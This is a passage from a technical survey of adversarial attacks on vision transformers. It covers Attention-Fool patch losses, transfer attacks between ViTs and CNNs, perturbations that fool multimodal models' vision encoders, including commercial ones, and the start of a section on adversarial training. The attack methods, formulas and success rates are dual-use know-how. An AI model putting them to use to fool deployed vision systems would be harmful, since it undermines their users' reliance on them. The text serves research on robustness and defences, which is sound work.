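Attention-Fool acts on the scores before softmax. Let Bⱼₚ be the scaled dot product between query j and the key of the attacked patch p. There are two versions of the loss for a single head:

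- The all-query loss is the average of Bⱼₚ over all n queries, (1/n)·Σⱼ Bⱼₚ.
- The class-token loss is the single score B_cls,ₚ, where the query belongs to the class token.

The attacker must then combine the losses of all heads and layers, without knowing in advance which head is easiest to attack. Lovisotto and colleagues use a smooth maximum, ln Σ exp(loss), first over heads and then over layers. Its gradient gives more weight to heads whose loss is already high. If two heads have losses of 3 and 1, the first gets 88% of the weight. The attack adds this combined loss to the cross-entropy loss and maximises the sum.

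Before computing the scores, the attack divides each head's queries and keys by their average length. The attack fails if this step is omitted, with ViT-B keeping 81.6% accuracy under the all-query loss, compared with 3.1% under cross-entropy alone. Lovisotto and colleagues think the heads' losses are not comparable unless rescaled. Unscaled scores might also outweigh the cross-entropy loss.

The choice of a smooth maximum matters less. A plain mean over heads and layers works about as well, leaving ViT-B with the same 0.1% and DeiT-B with 17.5% instead of 19.3%. A hard maximum, which targets one head at a time, makes the attack much weaker, leaving them with 45.5% and 58.5%.

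### Results for one patch in the corner

Lovisotto and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with one 16 × 16 adversarial patch, aligned with the top-left image patch. Every attack ran for 250 steps. They also tried PGD with momentum, which steps along a running average of past gradients instead of the latest gradient. The table gives robust accuracy in percent. "CE" stands for cross-entropy and "class" for the class-token loss.

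| Model | No attack | CE | CE + class | Momentum, CE | Momentum, CE + class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6 | 55.1 | – | 49.0 | – |
| ViT-T | 73.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 13.5 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B-384 | 86.4 | 31.2 | 13.0 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-T | 69.4 | 19.8 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 36.0 | 33.7 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B-384 | 82.0 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 41.7 | 40.6 |

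Plain PGD overstated the robustness of most of these ViTs by a wide margin. DeiT-T classified about a fifth of the images correctly under plain PGD, but none under the strongest attack. DeiT-B's accuracy fell from 36.0% under plain PGD to 13.1% under the strongest attack.

Momentum accounted for much of this drop in accuracy without any attention loss. On ViT-B, momentum alone lowered accuracy by 10.4 points and the class-token loss alone by 10.9. On DeiT-B, momentum alone lowered it by 19.2 points and the class-token loss alone by only 2.3, which is within the sampling error. Adding the loss to momentum lowered it by another 3.7 points (z = 2.3 if the two results are treated as independent). For the DeiTs, then, ordinary PGD was weak mainly because it optimised poorly. Momentum averages gradients across steps, so it might also strengthen a weak attention signal that points the same way at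 every step, but the experiments don't separate that effect from better optimisation in general.

The evidence for the attention loss is strongest on the larger ViTs. Adding it to an attack that already used momentum cut the number of images classified correctly from 31 to 1 for ViT-B and from 132 to 19 for ViT-B-384. It does not always help. The all-query loss with momentum left DeiT-B's accuracy at 19.3%, slightly above the 16.8% for cross-entropy alone.

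Smaller patches are much less effective. With the class-token loss and momentum, a 12 × 12 patch, which covers 56% of the token's pixels, reduced ViT-B's accuracy to 6.3% and DeiT-B's to 39.2%. An 8 × 8 patch reduced them to 50.1% and 65.3%.

An attacker could avoid the gradient problem by not using gradients. Lovisotto and colleagues tried Patch-RS, a black-box random-search attack, which left ViT-B with 49.8% accuracy and DeiT-B with 57.3%. Even imperfect gradients evidently guide an attack much better than random search does.

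### Position, target and the comparison with Patch-Fool

The corner is a favourable place for a ResNet. When Lovisotto and colleagues moved the patch to the centre, ResNet-50 fell from 49.0% to 31.1% under the momentum attack. The strongest attacks at the centre left ViT-B with 0.2% and DeiT-B with 11.7%. The 224-pixel ViTs are therefore still weaker than ResNet-50, but DeiT-B's deficit shrinks from 36 points to 19. DeiT-B-384 changes places with the ResNet. In the corner its lowest score, 39.8%, is below ResNet-50's, while at the centre it keeps at least 42.3%. (Its patch covers a third as much of the image, so this is not a like-for-like test.)

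As in Patch-Fool, the ResNet was not tested with an attack designed for its weaknesses. Adding momentum to PGD still lowered its score by 6 points with the patch in the corner and 10 with it at the centre, so plain PGD had overstated the ResNet's robustness too.

The attention loss, however, did not clearly improve targeted attacks, which count as successful only if the model gives a label the attacker chose. Lovisotto and colleagues tested one target class. With momentum, the class-token loss raised the success rate on ViT-B from 42.7% to 43.6% and on DeiT-B from 75.2% to 77.1%, but neither increase is distinguishable from chance. Without momentum, it reduced the rate on ViT-B from 30.0% to 19.5%. They suspect that the attention and cross-entropy losses need different weights in targeted attacks, because a targeted attacker minimises cross-entropy, which cannot go below zero.

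Adding momentum to PGD reversed the robustness ranking of ResNet-50 and DeiT-B. Plain PGD reached the target on 30.7% of images for ResNet-50 and 14.1% for DeiT-B, so DeiT-B looked much more robust. With momentum, the rates rose to 38.9% for ResNet-50 and 75.2% for DeiT-B.

Lovisotto and colleagues also compared their losses with Patch-Fool's attention loss, which acts after softmax. It left ViT-B with 17.5% accuracy and DeiT-B with 52.9%, far more than cross-entropy and momentum alone did. This agrees with the argument about small gradients, but they did not test the whole Patch-Fool attack, because they fixed the patch in the corner instead of selecting it and used PGD instead of the Adam optimiser. Poorly balanced losses may explain the result as well as softmax does, since the 52.9% is closer to the 63.5% that Fu and colleagues got by simply adding the two losses than to the 18.95% they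 got with their complete attack.

### Object detection

Attention-Fool had its largest effect on DETR, a detector that finds and labels the objects in a picture. DETR runs the image through a ResNet, treats each position of the resulting feature map as a token, and passes the tokens to a transformer. The usual score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP), which rewards correct labels and accurately placed boxes.

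Lovisotto and colleagues placed a patch near the top left corner of 100 images from COCO, a standard detection dataset, and tried to make DETR miss objects elsewhere. They left out boxes that mostly overlapped the patch. The attention loss targeted one of at least 625 keys in the transformer's first layer. They measured mAP with a 64 × 64 patch, which covers less than 0.64% of the image. They also tested dilated models, which have a feature map with twice the resolution.

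| ResNet inside DETR | No attack | CE | CE + attention loss | Attention loss alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 21.0 | 29.5 |
| ResNet-50, dilated | 54.3 | 17.7 | 7.3 | 15.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-101, dilated | 56.7 | 34.7 | 4.2 | 10.2 |

In the worst case, mAP falls from 54.4 to 2.1, even though the attacker doesn't use the detector's output. The attention loss alone is less reliable with smaller patches. On the plain ResNet-50 version, it does no better than cross-entropy with patches of 56 × 56 and 48 × 48 pixels.

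Lovisotto and colleagues then restored only the attacked token to its clean state, leaving the rest of the patched image unchanged. The mAP of the ResNet-101 version rose from 2.1 to 48.9, and the other three versions recovered to within about 1.5 points of their clean scores. Under the cross-entropy patch, the same repair raised the ResNet-101 version only from 31.8 to 33.4. This test is much better evidence than an attention map, because it shows that nearly all the damage comes through one token. It doesn't fully separate the effect of attention from that of the token's content, since the repair appears to replace the whole token, including both its key and its value.

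DETR also fits the gradient argument less well than one might expect. The attention loss helped so much in its first layer even though the weight term there is about a fifth of the value term, rather than a twentieth. Lovisotto and colleagues chose that layer because they expected the large activations from the ResNet to make the transition to the transformer fragile.

Semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel, also show how far a patch's effect spreads. Yuan and colleagues put a 150 × 150 patch in a corner and tried to make each model output labels they had chosen for the whole image. They scored the overlap between the output and those labels, so a lower score means a more robust model. A ResNet-101 model without attention scored 7.0%, and a ResNet-50 model with a global attention block scored 40.4%. A DeiT model scored 79.2%, while PoolFormer, which is built like a ViT but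 pools neighbouring features instead of using attention, scored 9.6%. The models differ in other parts too, but the attack worked better on the two with attention, whether they were built like CNNs or transformers.

Attention-Fool had no clear advantage in these tests. Against the DeiT model it scored 80.9%, compared with 81.6% for plain PGD and 82.4% for Patch-Fool. All the attacks were targeted, so the result matches what Lovisotto and colleagues found for targeted classification.

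### Attacks that build on the analysis

Attacking scores before softmax, as advised above, also worked better in a different setting. Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, attacked DETR with a dense perturbation of at most 8/255 instead of a patch. They pushed the attention scores of tokens inside detected objects towards a corrupted target. The most effective target made all scores equal, which lowered mAP from 42.1 to 0.97 in ten steps. Applying the same objective after softmax lowered it to 7.96. A target that reversed the order of the scores lowered mAP to 1.28 when applied before softmax and 7.45 when applied after.

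Equal scores let no key dominate, which is the opposite of what Attention-Fool aims for. Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the structure of attention, not in any one way of corrupting it. However, their perturbation also changes the ResNet features and the values, and they did not test whether restoring the clean attention would recover detection.

They compare their attack with one from *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025), which maximises a detection loss and reduced mAP to 4.1 with the same budget and number of steps. Their table also lists Attention-Fool at 21.0, but that figure matches the result of the visible-patch test on 100 images, where clean mAP was 53.0, so it is weak evidence of which attack is stronger.

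Some newer detectors avoid the original problem by using deformable attention, in which each query reads from a few positions that it selects itself, often four, so no key is available to every query. Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, found that an attack modelled mainly on Attention-Fool did little damage to such a detector, even with larger patches. They then attacked the selection of positions, using one patch to redirect the queries' pointers to a second patch, which contains the noise that misleads the model. Together the two patches brought average precision to zero. Part of their loss again acts on attention before softmax. The test used only 40 images, but that is enough to show a drop to zero.

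Other researchers have applied the idea to robots that act on camera images and written instructions. The attack in *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) rewards a patch for increasing its share of the attention from the words that matter for the action, and penalises increases elsewhere. *DRIFT* (2026) measured the attention a patch received during one failed attempt by a robot to pick up a bowl. The patch region covered 3.5% of the image tokens, and its share of the word "bowl"'s attention over the image rose from 1.7% before the attack to 28–33%. These figures are averages over all layers and heads in the first three steps, so some heads may have given the patch far more.

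## Whether attacks made on one architecture fool the other

Most of the attacks described so far use the weights of the model they target. A black-box attacker can instead transfer adversarial examples made on another model. In 2021, dense perturbations made on ViTs fooled ordinary ResNets less than half the time, and those made on ResNets fooled ViTs even less often. Later attacks transfer much better between the two architectures. However, patches the size of one token hardly transfer, so ViTs' vulnerability to them matters mainly when the attacker knows the model.

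### Transfer rates between model families

Mahmood and colleagues measured transfer between seven ImageNet models. For each source model i and target model j, they took m = 1,000 images that both models classified correctly and attacked them on the source. The transfer rate is the share that the target then misclassifies:

tᵢⱼ = (1/m) Σₖ [Cⱼ(Aᵢ(xₖ)) ≠ yₖ]

Here Aᵢ(xₖ) is the adversarial version of image xₖ made on the source, Cⱼ gives the target's label for it, and yₖ is the true label. The bracket is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 otherwise. The researchers ran FGSM, PGD and MIM (an iterative attack with momentum) and kept the highest of the three rates. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.062, or about 16 grey levels. White-box attacks had already defeated every model at that limit.

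The table gives the transfer rates, rounded to whole percentages. BiT stands for Big Transfer, and one of the ViT-L models takes images 512 pixels wide.

| Source | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-L (512) | BiT-50 | BiT-152 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | – | 89 | 40 | 41 | 27 | 44 | 40 |
| ViT-L | 91 | – | 65 | 40 | 27 | 44 | 41 |
| ViT-L (512) | 28 | 43 | – | 34 | 26 | 28 | 23 |
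| BiT-50 | 10 | 8 | 12 | – | 25 | 25 | 19 |
| BiT-152 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 28 | – | 15 | 12 |
| ResNet-50 | 24 | 19 | 25 | 55 | 24 | – | 87 |
| ResNet-152 | 26 | 22 | 27 | 54 | 27 | 89 | – |

The paper is inconsistent about where its table lists the source models. One paragraph puts them along the top, while the caption and the worked examples put them in the first column, as here. Separate experiments favour the second reading. *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) reports that MIM perturbations made on VGG19, a CNN, fooled a ViT-L on 12.8% of images, while those made on DeiT-B fooled ResNet-152 on 44.7%.

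Perturbations transfer well between similar models. Those made on ResNet-50 fool ResNet-152 on 86.7% of images, and those made on ViT-B fool ViT-L on 89.1%. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found rates of 91.1% to 93.4% among ViTs that classify medical images. The rates are much lower between ResNets and ViTs, and they depend on which family the perturbations were made on. Perturbations made on BiT-50 fool the 512-pixel ViT-L on only 11.8% of images, but those made on that ViT fool BiT-50 on 34.3%. Averaged over all pairs, perturbations made on the ViTs fool the ResNets 37% of the time, and those made on the ResNets fool the ViTs 24% of the time.

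Differences other than attention also affect how well attacks transfer. The Big Transfer models are convolutional, yet their perturbations fool the ResNets on only 18% of images on average, half the rate for perturbations made on ViTs. Perturbations made on one Big Transfer model fool the other on only 25% or 28% of images, depending on the direction. Input size matters too. Perturbations made on the 224-pixel ViT-L fool the 512-pixel version on 64.5% of images, and the reverse rate is 43.4%. ViT-B and ViT-L differ in depth, but when their input size is the same, the rate is about 90% in both directions.

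### An ensemble of a ViT and a CNN

Mahmood and colleagues thought these low rates could be used for defence. They paired the 512-pixel ViT-L with BiT-152 in an ensemble that picks one of the two models at random to classify each image. Suppose an attacker runs MIM on the ViT alone. The attack succeeds 100% of the time when the ViT is picked and 26.3% of the time when BiT-152 is, for an average of 63.15%. The ensemble's robust accuracy would then be 36.85%, compared with 0% for the ViT alone.

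A white-box attacker has no reason to attack only one of the models, though. The researchers' self-attention gradient attack (SAGA) uses both gradients in each step:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(w_C ∇L_C + w_V φ ⊙ ∇L_V)

L_C and L_V are the losses of the CNN and the ViT, and the attacker chooses the weights w_C and w_V to balance them. The map φ is the ViT's attention rollout multiplied by the image. It therefore gives the ViT's gradient more weight where the ViT attends strongly and where the pixels are bright.

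SAGA fooled the ensemble on 91.8% of ImageNet images, 84.4% of CIFAR-100 images and 74.0% of CIFAR-10 images. It also did better than an attack that simply adds the two gradients. That attack lacks both the balancing weights and the attention map, so the comparison does not show how much the attention map contributes.

The ensemble did much better against black-box attacks. Against RayS, which adjusts an image over up to 10,000 queries using only the returned labels, the ensemble's robust accuracy on ImageNet was 32.1 percentage points higher than a single model's. On CIFAR-10, the researchers also tested an attacker who uses the ensemble to label all the training images, trains a substitute ViT on those labels, and uses the substitute to craft adversarial images for the ensemble. The ensemble kept 57% accuracy, 26.2 points more than a single model.

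Part of the gain against RayS may come from choosing a model at random rather than from mixing architectures. The ensemble can return two different labels for the same image, which disrupts a search that relies on labels. A random choice between two ViTs would also return inconsistent labels, so it would make a good control. The result for the substitute attack depends on how poorly perturbations transfer from a ViT to a CNN, and later attacks transfer much better. An attacker could also train one substitute of each architecture and run SAGA on the pair.

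### Using every layer of the source

Naseer and colleagues suspected that perturbations made on ViTs transfer badly because the attacks are weak, rather than because ViTs learn weak features, since perturbations made on larger and more accurate models did not transfer better. MIM perturbations made on DeiT-T, which has 5 million parameters, fooled ResNet-152 on 45.6% of images, slightly more than those made on DeiT-B, which has 86 million.

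An ordinary attack raises the loss computed from the class token after the last layer. An attacker can instead pass the class token from every layer to the model's final classifier, which turns a 12-layer ViT into 12 classifiers that share most of their weights. The attacker then raises their combined loss. A perturbation that fools all 12 is less likely to depend on a quirk of the last few layers.

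The first six of these classifiers have almost no accuracy in the DeiTs, because the final classifier was trained only on the last layer's class token. Naseer and colleagues therefore added a small module after each layer to refine its output. The module arranges the 196 patch tokens in their original 14 × 14 grid, applies a convolutional block and averages the result into one vector, which it adds to a linearly transformed class token. They left the ViT's weights unchanged and trained the modules for one pass through ImageNet, which took less than a day on a single GPU.

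The table gives fooling rates in percent for perturbations made on DeiT-B and limited to 16 grey levels. DIM is a variant of MIM that randomly resizes and pads the image during the attack.

| Attack | Target | Last layer only | All layers | All layers, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | ResNet-152 | 44.7 | 54.3 | 70.2 |
| MIM | ViT-L | 57.5 | 70.4 | 81.3 |
| DIM | ResNet-152 | 59.1 | 78.4 | 84.9 |
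| DIM | ViT-L | 61.4 | 79.1 | 78.9 |

Attacking all layers helps in every row. The gain from refinement is harder to interpret because the modules add convolutions to the source model, so it is no longer a pure ViT. This may be why refinement helps more against ResNet-152 than against ViT-L. Smaller models also gain less. With DIM, the full method raises DeiT-T's rate against ResNet-152 only from 68.3% to 70.8%.

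The perturbations also transferred from classification to object detection. The detector DETR scored 38.5 mAP on clean images. Perturbations optimised with DIM to change DeiT-B's classification lowered this to 19.9, and those optimised with the full method lowered it to 11.1.

### Changing the gradient

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, treated the attention weights as constants when computing the gradient, so the perturbation was optimised only for its effect through the values. With ViT-B/16 as the source, this raised the average success rate against other ViTs to 42.5%, from either 27.0% or 29.9% (the paper gives both figures). They reason that attention patterns are highly specific to each model, so a perturbation tuned to one model's patterns works poorly on others.

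Attention-Fool instead strengthens the attention part of the gradient. The two findings are compatible if exploiting attention works well against a known model but poorly against others. The size of the effect is still surprising, because Lovisotto and colleagues found that the attention part is only about a twentieth of the value part in most layers. Ignoring it in any one layer should therefore change the direction of the perturbation at few pixels. These differences may add up as the gradient passes back through 12 layers.

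Wei and colleagues' second technique, PatchOut, updates the perturbation on a new random selection of 130 of the 196 image patches at each of ten steps. Despite its name, PatchOut produces a dense perturbation, because a given patch has a chance of only (66/196)¹⁰, or about 1 in 50,000, of never being selected. A third technique adds a reward for moving the image further from the original in L2 distance.

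With ViT-B/16 as the source, all three techniques together raised the success rate against ordinary CNNs from 10.6% to 36.2%. Alone, ignoring the attention gradients raised it to 18.8%, the distance reward to 16.6% and PatchOut to 12.6%. The distance reward, which has nothing to do with attention or image patches, helped almost as much as the change to attention. Averaged over four source models, the full attack fooled ViTs on 58.7% of images, ordinary CNNs on 42.6% and adversarially trained CNNs on 22.4%.

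Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization*, remove only the extreme gradients, which they argue reflect peculiarities of the source model. As the gradient passes back through each layer, their method zeroes the largest and smallest token gradients in each channel. In the attention maps, it zeroes the whole row and column of each extreme entry. It also scales down the remaining gradients. Zeroing one token at each extreme improved transfer, but zeroing more than three made it worse.

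Applying the method to one part of the model at a time again showed that attention mattered most. With ViT-B/16 as the source, regularising only the attention gradients raised the success rate against ViTs from 56.2% to 67.4%, while regularising only the small networks between attention operations raised it to 57.3%.

Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *TESSER*, combine several such changes. Their attack cuts off attention gradients in the deepest layers, rescales each token's gradient according to the length of the token's vector, and slightly blurs the attacked image at every step. They treat a long vector as a sign that the token matters to the prediction, and describe the method as favouring such tokens. The printed formula does the opposite for any positive λ. It multiplies the gradient by

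γ + λ(1 − â)

where â is 0 for the shortest token and 1 for the longest, so the shortest tokens get the largest multiplier. Favouring short tokens may even be sensible, since the longest tokens in some ViTs sit in plain background and have lost the content of their own patches.

The blur lowers the share of high-frequency energy in the perturbation from 52–55% to 45–47%. Shao and colleagues found that fine noise harms ResNets far more than plain ViTs, so coarse perturbations seem more likely to work on both designs.

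### How far the barrier has fallen

Zhang et al. and Guesmi and Shafique used the same four source models, the same targets and the same dense budget of 16 grey levels. The success rates below, in percent, are their results averaged over the four sources, excluding each source's success against itself.

| Attack | Other ViTs | CNNs | Adversarially trained CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | 49.8 | 36.4 | 21.1 |
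| Ignoring attention gradients | 65.2 | 49.4 | 29.3 |
| Token gradient regularisation | 74.0 | 56.7 | 33.8 |
| ATT | 80.4 | 67.6 | 43.8 |
| TESSER | 85.0 | 74.4 | 53.6 |

(ATT, short for adaptive token tuning, is an attack from 2024 that also weakens gradients in attention. The second row does not include PatchOut or the distance reward.)

Success against CNNs doubles from the first row to the last, with the same source models and budget. The low transfer that researchers measured in 2021 was therefore largely due to the limits of their attacks. Even with TESSER, success rates on ViT and CNN targets still differ by about ten points.

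TESSER's lead over earlier attacks is smaller than the paper reports. Its headline success rate of 86.88% against ViTs includes attacks on the source models themselves, which succeed 100% of the time. The paper also reports a lead of 10.9% over ATT on CNNs, but its results table shows 6.8 percentage points. Guesmi and Shafique tuned several settings separately for each source model, which may also have improved TESSER's results.

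The source model affects transfer as much as the attack method does. TESSER's perturbations fool CNNs on 83% of images when made on PiT-B and 82% when made on Visformer-S, but 59% when made on the plain ViT-B/16. PiT shrinks its grid of tokens from stage to stage, as a CNN shrinks its feature maps, and Visformer uses convolutions. But CaiT-S, which has neither feature, reaches 74%, so similarity to a CNN explains only part of the difference.

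Similarity also seems to matter in the other direction. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) tests perturbations made on four CNNs at once. A basic attack fooled a plain ViT on 32.2% of images, PiT on 52.6%, Swin on 65.3% and Visformer on 67.5%.

A single CNN can now be enough to make an attack that fools a ViT. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), perturbations made on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16 on 71.3% of images, 21.8 points more than the best earlier method. The attack optimises the compressed representation that an image-generating network uses, instead of the pixels. This favours coarse, smooth changes, as TESSER's blur does. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that perturbations made on adversarially trained models transfer better than those made on ordinary models, both from CNNs to ViTs and from ViTs to CNNs.

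### Small, large and printed patches

All the transfer attacks above change the whole image. Gu and colleagues tested adversarial patches that cover a single token and found that these hardly transfer to other images or models. This is unsurprising because they had optimised each patch for one image on one model, and a shift of one pixel made most patches fail even on the same image.

An attacker can optimise one pattern to work across many images, as *CaptionFool* did against a captioning model using seven image patches. Transferring an attack to an unknown model is harder. The high fooling rates of DeiTs under one-patch attacks therefore apply to an attacker who has the model's weights, and are little evidence of how well an attacker with only a different ViT would do.

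Larger patches might be expected to do better. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, adapted a method that other researchers had designed for making patches, wearable on clothing, to attack CNN-based detectors. The method varies the patch's angle, size and lighting during optimisation and adds fabric-like creases. Cools and colleagues applied it to four ViTs that they had fine-tuned to distinguish images of people from other images. The share of people that each model missed was as follows.

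| Model | People missed with the patch |
|---|---|
| ViT, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 40.0% |
| DINOv3 | 65.2% |
| ViT, described as trained on ImageNet-1k | 66.4% |
| DINO | 99.97% |

Cools and colleagues present these results as transfer from CNNs to ViTs, but they seem to have transferred only the technique. They list a different number of training steps for each ViT, which implies that they optimised a new patch on each one. They give only one example of a patch moved between models, a single photograph in which a patch made for the first ViT in the table lowered the third ViT's probability for "person" from 99.35% to 30.28%.

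The patches also covered 30–60% of the image, roughly 60 to 120 times the area of one token. A patch that large may simply hide the person. Cools and colleagues leave the obvious control, a patch of random noise, to future work. Their measure also counts people whom the model would have missed without a patch. In one test without patches, DINOv3 missed 31% of the people.

Printed patches give a more direct test of transfer. APRICOT is a collection of photographs of printed adversarial patches made for older detectors. In *A Comparative Analysis of CNN and Vision Transformer Object Detectors*, Wang, Elhenawy and colleagues (2026) ran two newer detectors on these photographs. YOLO11m is a CNN, while RT-DETR-50, like DETR, passes a CNN's features to a transformer.

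YOLO11m made 123 misclassifications and 1,052 detections that the researchers counted as robust. RT-DETR-50, which is transformer-based, made 406 misclassifications and 1,417 robust detections. If the two counts do not overlap, misclassifications make up about 10% of YOLO11m's total and 22% of RT-DETR-50's. But RT-DETR-50 also found more objects, and its overall detection score was slightly higher, at 0.17 compared with 0.15. These numbers do not establish that either design is safer, and working out how many errors the patches caused would require comparing the same scenes without them.

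### Sparse perturbations

Changes to scattered pixels also transfer poorly, at least from CNNs to transformers. In *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, Song and Jung (2026) used ResNet-50 as the source model and aimed to change about 10% of the pixels, by at most 10 grey levels each. This is about 5,000 pixels, twenty times as many as one image patch contains.

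They compared two kinds of attack. Methods such as sPGD search for the best pixels separately in every image. GPG and TSAA instead train a network on many images to generate the positions and the changes in one pass. The training loss for this network includes a penalty on the number of changed pixels, and its weight is normally fixed in advance for each stage of training. Song and Jung adjust that weight after every pass through the training data. With ρ as the share of pixels changed and ρ* as the target share, the update is

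v ← (1 − c)·v + κ·(ρ − ρ*)/ρ*, then λ ← max(0, λ + v)

λ is the weight of the penalty, κ sets the size of each adjustment, and c determines how much of the previous adjustment v carries over. λ rises if the network changes too many pixels and falls if it changes too few. A lower λ lets the network add pixels back in more useful places. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Attack | Pixels changed | ResNet-50 (source) | Five other CNNs | Five transformers |
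|---|---|---|---|---|
| sPGD, best version | 10.0 | 99.95 | 20.3 | 6.9 |
| TSAA | 10.9 | 75.4 | 25.2 | 7.5 |
| GPG | 11.7 | 80.7 | 33.0 | 9.1 |
| TSAA with feedback | 10.0 | 84.6 | 40.8 | 12.7 |
| GPG with feedback | 10.8 | 83.1 | 42.1 | 13.5 |

The attack that almost always succeeds on its source model transfers worst to the other models. Even the attack that transfers best fools the transformers on only about one image in seven. The type of architecture explains only part of the difference. GPG with feedback fooled Wide ResNet-50, a close relative of the source, on 73.8% of images and Inception-v3, another CNN, on 13.5%. The Inception-v3 rate is lower than the 16.8% for ViT-S and the 23.6% for TNT-S, a transformer that also divides each image patch into smaller ones.

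The generators meet the pixel budget only on average. Without feedback, more than 60% of the perturbations from GPG and TSAA change more than 10% of the image's pixels. When Song and Jung counted these as failures, GPG's average success rate over all ten targets was 8.0%, below sPGD's 13.6%. TSAA with feedback still had the highest average, but it was only 15.7%.

Their experiments all use attacks made on one CNN. In 2021, dense perturbations transferred worse from CNNs to ViTs than from ViTs to CNNs, so a sparse attack made on a ViT might transfer better to CNNs.

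### Vision encoders in multimodal models

Many multimodal models use a ViT to turn a picture into tokens, which a language model processes together with the user's text. An attacker who has a similar encoder may therefore be able to attack the system without access to its other parts. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on versions of the open multimodal model LLaVA with different encoders. Adversarial images transferred well between versions whose encoders were based on CLIP, but poorly between different groups of encoders. Sharing a language model had little effect on transfer.

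Attacks can also transfer to commercial models. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) reached success rates of up to 97% across GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*. Their attack finds the regions of an image where changes most affect a model's answers, then concentrates a faint perturbation there. One version uses an open model and never queries the target, while the other queries the target. The perturbations keep the signal-to-noise ratio above 30 decibels, so a typical change is less than about 8 grey levels. They are closer to dense perturbations than to adversarial patches, although the attacker chooses where to put them.

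*When Robots Obey the Patch* describes a patch that worked across different robot models, tasks and camera viewpoints. Training alternates between two stages to keep the patch from depending too closely on the source model. The first adds a faint perturbation to each training image that makes the patch less effective, and the second improves the patch until it works despite the perturbation. The objective also pushes the encoder's features away from their values on clean images instead of aiming for a particular label. The one-token attacks on DeiT were not optimised for transfer, but this result shows that a patch can transfer between models with ViT encoders when the attacker optimises it to do so.

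Other attackers may be able to change the tokens directly. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Token Manipulation Attacks on Cloud-Edge Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, studied systems in which a device encodes the picture and sends the tokens to a server. The attacker knows nothing about the model and intercepts 10% of the tokens. Reversing the sign of every number in these tokens lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-72B on MMBench, a set of questions about images, from 88.4% to 0.2%. Setting the same share of tokens to zero instead left it at 88.3%.

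Similarly, blacked-out patches, which only remove information, harm image classifiers much less than adversarial patches, which add misleading information. But an attacker who controls only pixels cannot set a token to an arbitrary value, so a patch covering 10% of the picture might do far less damage. The effect also varies greatly between models, and the same sign reversal lowered the accuracy of InternVL3.5-38B by only half a percentage point.

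## Defences for vision transformers and the guarantees they give

One-patch attacks work best when the attacker has the model's weights. Many ViTs have public weights, so a useful defence has to work against an attacker who knows the whole model. The evidence for most defences comes from tests against known attacks, whereas certified defences come with a proof that no adversarial patch up to a given size can change the label. ViTs suit certified defences better than CNNs do, even though one patch fools an undefended ViT more easily than an undefended CNN.

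### Adversarial training

Fu and colleagues tested whether adversarial training protects against Patch-Fool, an attack that can rewrite whole image patches. They trained DeiT-Ti and ResNet-18 on images with dense perturbations of up to 4/255, then attacked both models. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Model | Training | No attack | Dense PGD, 2/255 | 1 patch | 2 patches | 4 patches |
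|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | ordinary | 72.0 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-Ti | adversarial | 66.4 | 41.8 | 22.5 | 6.3 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-18 | ordinary | 71.8 | 0.0 | 12.7 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-18 | adversarial | 60.1 | 37.2 | 23.5 | 11.6 | 2.7 |

With one patch, the training shrinks the ResNet's lead from 8.7 points to 1.0, which is within sampling error. But the ResNet also lost twice as much clean accuracy. Among the images each trained model classifies correctly without an attack, one patch causes DeiT-Ti to misclassify about 66% and ResNet-18 about 61%. With two patches, the ResNet is clearly ahead (z = 6.6), so the training narrows the ViT's disadvantage without removing it.

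Stronger training of the same kind adds little. Doubling the perturbation size from 2/255 to 4/255 raised DeiT-Ti's accuracy against one patch from 19.8% to 22.5%, and against two patches from 5.9% to 6.3%. Training included no rewritten patches, so the models' improvement is perhaps surprisingly large.

Adversarial training runs an attack on every batch of images, so researchers prefer fast attacks that take a single gradient step. Training this way on sparse attacks can fail to protect against stronger ones. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) reports that a ResNet-18 variant trained on CIFAR-10 against one-step attacks on 20 pixels correctly classified 90.4% of images attacked this way and 77.5% of clean images. Under Sparse-AutoAttack, a suite of strong sparse attacks, its accuracy was 0.0%. Training with a 20-step attack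 raised that to 36.2%, and a loss that trades off clean against attacked accuracy raised it to 61.7%.

The one-step attack evidently picks the wrong pixels. Zhong and colleagues scaled its perturbations down by various amounts, and accuracy never fell below 69%, so the strength of the changes was not the problem. They also derived a bound on how abruptly the training gradient can change between two nearby sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂:

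‖∇L(θ₁) − ∇L(θ₂)‖ ≤ A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + B

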